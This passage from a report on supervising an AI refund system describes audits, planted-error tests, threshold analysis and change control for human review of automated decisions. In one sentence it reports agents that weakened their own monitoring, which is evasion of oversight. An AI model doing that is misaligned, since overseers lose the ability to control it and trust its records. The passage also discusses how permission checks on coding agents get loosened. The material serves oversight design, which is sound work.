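**Errors nobody thought to plant.** All 901 of Houston's completed cases had satisfactory results, which could mean that the analysts were excellent or that the cases were too easy. Officers may likewise catch every familiar fraud and miss a new kind of mistake by the AI. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes a way to detect this by comparing two miss rates:

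$$\rho = \frac{\text{share of the system's own errors that reviewers miss}}{\text{share of independently planted errors that reviewers miss}}$$

If the miss rate for real errors divided by the miss rate for planted errors is 1, the planted errors are about as hard to catch as the real ones. Suppose auditors recheck 200 cases from the queue and find that the AI got 60 wrong and that officers approved 24 of those, so the officers missed 40% of the real errors. If they missed only 20% of the planted ones, the ratio is 2 and the test overstated how well they catch real errors. The company should use the 60% catch rate from the audit in its calculations and model its next planted errors on the 24 that officers missed.

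An audit like this works only where errors are common. With one error in every 100 large refunds, auditors would have to recheck about 6,000 refunds to find 60 errors. At 15 minutes each, that would take 1,500 hours. When errors are this rare, planting them is the only practical way to measure the catch rate.

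## Checking from the records that the rule still binds

A rule that passed every test before deployment can stop working later, for example if a software update disables a trigger or officers get used to approving. The refund company can check its records to see whether the trigger fired when it should have, whether the action was held for review, and whether the reviewer's answer changed anything. If the answer to any of these is no, the rule no longer binds, even if every case is still signed.

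### Did the trigger fire when it should?

The review queue contains only the cases that the triggers sent there, so any they missed are among the 9,500 or so requests a day that the system settles alone. Where a trigger depends on a recorded fact, such as the amount, a second program can reapply the written rule to every request. Someone other than the author of the original trigger should write the second program, or both may contain the same mistake. This check will still miss requests whose records are wrong, so auditors also need to check a random sample by hand against bank statements and delivery records.

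Suppose auditors check 400 refund requests that the system settled alone over a month, and find six that met a written trigger but never reached an officer. Four were payments to a new bank account that the system had recorded as going to the original card. The other two belonged to large refunds that the system had split across two order numbers. Six in 400 is 1.5%, or about 140 requests a day. The Clopper–Pearson method gives a 95% interval of 0.55% to 3.2%:

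$$9{,}500 \times 0.0055 \approx 50 \qquad\qquad 9{,}500 \times 0.032 \approx 310$$

If all 500 requests that officers see each day belong in the queue, the triggers are missing between 9% and 38% of the cases they should send. Fixing the triggers would add about 140 cases a day to a queue that already takes up nearly all of the officers' time. The company would have to add two officers or escalate fewer low-confidence requests.

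Even if an audit found no misses in 400 requests, there could be up to about 70 misses a day, at 95% confidence. Larger samples narrow the range. With 24 misses in 1,600 requests, the estimate would still be about 140 a day, but the interval would shrink to between 90 and 210.

American lawyers use the same method, which they call elusion testing. A party that has to hand over relevant documents reviews a random sample of those it left out. According to a decision summarised by the law firm Sidley, these samples typically contain 1,000 to 2,400 documents. In an example from ACEDS's *There is no one size fits all sample size*, reviewers find three relevant documents in a sample of 1,078, so the discarded pile probably contains between 60 and 810 relevant documents.

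Nobody should be able to predict which cases the auditors will pick. US laboratories that screen cervical smears must re-examine at least 10% of the slides their screeners read as negative, and the screeners should not know which ones.

Auditors may also find wrong decisions that met no trigger. The company should count these separately, because the remedy is a new trigger or threshold, not a software repair.

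### Did the action wait?

For every escalated refund, the company can compare the time of the officer's decision with the time the money left. If the money left first, the hold failed. Software can check every escalation, 10,500 in a month of 21 working days, so the company doesn't need to take a sample. The payment time should come from the bank, because a system that released a refund early may also have logged it wrongly. The company should first make sure the clocks agree. If the bank's clock is two minutes slow, a refund approved at 10:00 and paid at 10:01 will appear to have been paid at 9:59, before it was approved.

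Timestamps cover only situations that have already occurred. The company can test others by attempting a 1,500-euro refund to its own account while no officer is logged in, while the confidence score is missing, and while the approval software is switched off. The money should stay on hold each time. Twenty successful holds are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%, so varying the conditions is more useful than repeating one test. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also recommends drills that measure how long it takes to stop the system. An officer could suspend all refunds for ten minutes at a quiet hour and record when the last payment went out.

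Permissions need a similar test. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* describes an agent whose policy allows it only to read data but whose credentials also let it make changes. Comparing the policy with the credentials reveals the conflict, but only an attempted change shows whether another control would block it.

### What approval rates can and cannot show

An approval rate of 97%, like the one for Claude Code's permission prompts, fits both a good system and inattentive reviewers. Two hypothetical teams of refunds officers show how the same approval rate can hide very different work:

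| | Careful team | Inattentive team |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cases approved | 970 (97%) | 970 (97%) |
| Wrong decisions by the system, according to an audit | 32 | 150 |
| Wrong decisions stopped | 28 (88%) | 20 (13%) |
| Correct decisions overturned | 2 | 10 |
| Approvals in under 30 seconds | 1% | 64% |
| Approvals after opening the delivery record | 96% | 21% |

The most important difference between teams is how many wrong AI decisions each one received, which the audit measures. To count them, auditors have to recheck a random sample of approved cases as well as overturned ones. Planted errors give a second measure of the share of errors each team catches.

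*Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that an operator who never overrides a system with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing. A record with no overrides is a useful warning sign, but only if it covers enough cases. If 1 in 100 large refunds is wrong, an officer who reviews 100 of them has a 37% chance of seeing no errors.

A very short review time can prove that a proper review did not happen, as at Cigna, but a long one proves little because the officer may have left the case open while away. The company should look at the share of approvals that were faster than any careful review in its timed trials, rather than the average time, which can hide a large group of instant approvals. It can also log whether the officer opened the evidence. Officers who know about this log may start opening records without reading them, so it cannot replace the audit.

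Written reasons help if officers have to give them for approvals too, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends. For example, an officer might enter the serial number that settled a laptop claim. At 20 seconds each, reasons for all 500 cases would take 2.8 hours a day, but the officers have less than 2 hours to spare. The company could require reasons only in the 150 "ask first" cases, which would take 50 minutes a day.

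*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) says that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean oversight is good, and recommends reading individual cases alongside the figures. Officers might overturn many decisions because the system has become worse or because they object too readily. A low number of customer complaints is equally ambiguous, since customers may not know how to complain or may fear the consequences.

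Automated checks need similar care. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that at Gusto, a company that uses Claude Code, about 10% of session transcripts since mid-May 2026 included an action that auto mode had blocked. This rate shows that the check is active. Vorwerck presents it as evidence that the check works without slowing legitimate tasks, but Gusto would have to examine a sample of blocked and allowed actions to know whether the check blocks the right ones.

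*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* notes that if approvals turn out to be a formality, the system is more autonomous than documented. The refund company should then decide whether it accepts the risk of letting the system act alone, since that is already happening. The paper also calls for safeguards against using approval logs to punish staff.

### Comparing cases on either side of a threshold

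A threshold creates a natural experiment, because cases just above and just below it are nearly alike but only one side gets the extra attention. Statisticians call the comparison a regression discontinuity design. If $x$ is the score, $c$ the threshold and $Y$ the outcome, the effect at the threshold is the size of the jump there:

$$\tau = \lim_{x \downarrow c} E[Y \mid x] - \lim_{x \uparrow c} E[Y \mid x]$$

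TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, used this method on 23 language editions of Wikipedia. Software scored each edit for how likely it was to be damaging and put a coloured flag on those above certain thresholds. Volunteer moderators then decided whether to undo the edit. The researchers compared edits whose scores, which run from 0 to 1, were within 0.03 of a threshold. Their estimates for English Wikipedia were:

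| Flag | Edits undone just below the threshold | Edits undone just above it |
|---|---|---|
| "Maybe damaging" | 5.5–5.8% | 16.8–17.7% |
| "Likely damaging" | 24.3–25.8% | 46.1–48.7% |

The flags clearly changed what moderators did, but the jump in reversals alone does not show that the extra reversals were right. TeBlunthuis and colleagues therefore also checked how often a third person restored an edit that a moderator had undone. For editors without an account, the share of undone edits that were restored fell slightly at the "likely damaging" threshold, from 3.08% to 2.81%. So the flags did not seem to make moderators undo more good edits from this group.

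The refund company can use errors in final decisions as its outcome. Suppose it escalates requests scored below 97%. Auditors check 500 requests scored just above 97%, which the system settled alone, and find 55 wrong decisions. They find 25 among 500 scored just below 97%, which officers reviewed. Review appears to lower the error rate from 11% to 5%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval about 3 to 9). The drop reflects both the errors officers corrected and the errors they introduced. If review changed nothing, the error rate would be about the same on both sides of the threshold, or slightly higher below it, where the system is less confident.

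The comparison depends on several assumptions:

- **Nobody steers cases across the threshold.** Customers who know about the 1,000-euro limit may claim 990. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022), a study of Facebook, used the McCrary test to look for an unusual jump in the number of cases at the threshold, and found none. The refund company would probably find one at 1,000 euros even without fraud, because shops price many products at 999. Its confidence threshold is a better place for the comparison.
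- **Nothing else changes at the threshold.** On some Wikipedia editions, bots automatically undid edits above the highest threshold, which made the effect of the flag there harder to isolate. The refund company should leave out requests that another trigger escalated.
- **The cases would otherwise be similar.** The Facebook study compared users' behaviour before the threshold applied to them, when there should have been no jump. The refund company could compare customers' past claims. It should also repeat the analysis with wider and narrower bands of scores.

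Even if these assumptions hold, the result applies only near the threshold. Officers who help with requests scored around 97% may do better or worse with those scored at 60%.

### How rules loosen in use

People may gradually remove checks without anyone deciding to abandon the rule. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a standing permission for shell commands, which let the agent run programs and change files. For 5% of users, the permission covered any command. Another 43% had allowed programs such as Python, which is nearly as broad. So nearly everyone who had created such a permission had made it very broad.

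The share of users with a standing permission was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with checks off.

These figures do not measure the resulting harm. Some users may work on isolated computers where a mistake would do little harm, and someone who clicked "don't ask again" once counts towards the 62%. Anthropic published the numbers in support of auto mode. People may also replace approval with another kind of supervision. Bengio and colleagues cite Anthropic research suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. Vorwerck describes a Gusto engineer who goes back to checking each action when working on live infrastructure.

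An organisation cannot count on every user to do this. At the refund company, each exception might look reasonable: regular customers are exempt from one trigger, a popular blender is exempt from another, and a manager raises a limit for the holidays. To see their combined effect, the company can apply the original rule to last month's requests. If that rule would have escalated 500 cases a day and the current one escalates 350, the exceptions have removed 30% of the reviews. The company can then ask whether it meant to cut reviews by that much.

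### Who may change the rule

Banks already face this problem with software that searches transactions for signs of money laundering. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates requires banks to limit access to this software. Under its *Automated Transaction Monitoring*, either the compliance officer, the officer responsible for money-laundering reports, or senior management should approve changes. Banks should test the software before and after it goes into service, and document its thresholds and the assumptions behind them.

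The refund company should make its escalation rule easier to tighten than to loosen. Any officer should be able to escalate more cases immediately, provided that the shift lead checks the effect on the queue, but only the head of customer operations should be able to escalate fewer. Since fewer reviews save that department money, someone from outside it should examine the evidence first. US bank regulators call this "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says that the challenger needs expertise, independence and enough standing to get changes made. The guidance is not binding and excludes generative and agentic AI, but these three conditions suit the refund company too.

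The system should have no permission to change the rule, the holds or the logs, since OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

Before moving a threshold, the company should try several values on past cases. CBUAE's *Rule Definition and Pre-Implementation Testing* suggests raising and lowering thresholds in a test environment and measuring the effect on alerts. If the refund company tries 800, 1,000 and 1,500 euros on the last three months of requests, it will learn how many cases each value sends to officers. To estimate how many refunds between 800 and 1,000 euros were errors, auditors have to check a sample of them, because nobody reviewed them at the time.

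The record of a change should contain the old and new values, the reason, the evidence, the expected number of cases, the names of the people who requested and approved it, and a date for checking the result. Some changes also make earlier tests out of date. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* lists several that would normally void an assessment, including a new area of use, an action with more serious consequences, the removal of an important control and a model change that could alter tested behaviour. The refund company might write:

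| Change | Test before it takes effect |
|---|---|
| New model, instructions or tools | Shadow run, calibration check and new confidence threshold |
| New type of action or product | Scoring on the five questions, then a trial on past or simulated cases |
| Higher payment threshold | Trial on three months of requests, with an audit of cases between the old and new values |
| New review screen, caseload or speed target | Planted errors |
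| New payment software | Test refunds that the software should hold |
| Corrected spelling in a message to officers | None |

Some faults need an urgent change before testing is complete. The Federal Reserve accepts in its guidance that a bank may sometimes have to use a model before validating it, with limits on its use or closer monitoring in the meantime. The refund company could let an emergency change last 48 hours, after which the previous version returns unless the head of customer operations renews the change. CBUAE's *Post-Implementation Testing, Tuning, and Validation* (2021) calls for reassessing thresholds at regular intervals and after any significant irregularity, so the company should not wait for someone to propose a change.

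### Relaxing a rule after good performance

A good record can justify fewer reviews, as Bengio and colleagues propose, but a short record can look much better than it is. Suppose that in one month officers review 300 refunds of 1,000 to 1,500 euros and overturn none, so a manager suggests raising the threshold to 1,500 euros.

By the $3/n$ rule, the true rate of reversals could still be as high as 1%. If the average refund is 1,250 euros, a review could be saving up to 12.50 euros, about three times its cost. The company can be confident that reviews no longer pay for themselves only after about 940 refunds without a reversal:

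$$\frac{3}{n} \times 1{,}250 < 4 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n > 937.5$$

At 300 a month, this takes just over three months. About 560 refunds would be enough if the company knew that every one was correct. It needs more because officers miss 40% of errors, so a record without reversals can still contain mistakes. Officers who check less carefully also record fewer reversals, so a company that relied on the lack of reversals would remove reviews where nobody had been checking.

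The calculation also assumes that future claims will resemble past ones. Fraudsters may start filing claims of 1,000 to 1,500 euros once they notice that the company pays those immediately. The company can limit this risk by relaxing the rule in stages. For two months, a random half of the refunds in this range could skip review, and auditors could compare final errors in the two halves. This gives stronger evidence than a comparison around the threshold because chance alone decides which refunds get a review. If the results are good, the company could raise the threshold but keep sending one refund in ten to an officer to keep its evidence current. The record of the change should state how many errors will lead the company to restore the old threshold.

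### A monthly report that forces action

The checks are useful only if a bad result leads to a response. The refund company can put them on one page, with limits and consequences that it agreed on beforehand:

**Refund system: intervention rule, monthly report**
Owner: head of customer operations. Independent reader: head of internal audit.

| Measure | Result | Limit | What happens beyond the limit |
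|---|---|---|---|
| Audited requests that met a trigger but never reached an officer | 6 of 400 | 3 | Every action of the affected class goes to a person until a repair passes a test |
| Refunds paid before an officer decided | 0 of 10,500 | 0 | The system stops paying refunds of that class the same day |
| Test refunds that the software failed to hold | 0 of 20 | 0 | The system stops paying refunds of that class the same day |
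| Planted errors caught | 36 of 50 | At least 38 | Below 38, a longer test; below 30, a second officer for every "ask first" case |
| Correct test decisions overturned | 3 of 100 | 4 | Officers must ask for evidence before overturning a decision |
| Approvals in under 30 seconds | 4% | 5% | The shift lead rechecks 50 of them, and the daily caseload falls by a tenth |
| Highest running total on the error chart | 4 | 5 | The response set out for the chart takes effect |
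| Reviews removed by exceptions since launch | 8% | 10% | All exceptions lapse unless the owner renews them |
| Changes without a complete record | 0 | 0 | The previous version of the rule returns |

Two results are outside their limits. Until the company repairs the triggers, it has to refer a refund decision to a person whenever the money would go to a new bank account or the system might have split the order. It also has to extend the planted-error test to 200 cases. Neither step needs a meeting, and the owner cannot waive a limit without using the change procedure. The company treats an unmeasured result as outside its limit, because otherwise staff could avoid a bad result by skipping the check.

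The limits should allow for chance where a few failures are tolerable. If one in 400 unescalated requests meets a trigger on average, an audit of 400 will find more than three such requests only about 2% of the time. The limit for refunds paid before approval should be zero, because a single case proves that the hold can fail.
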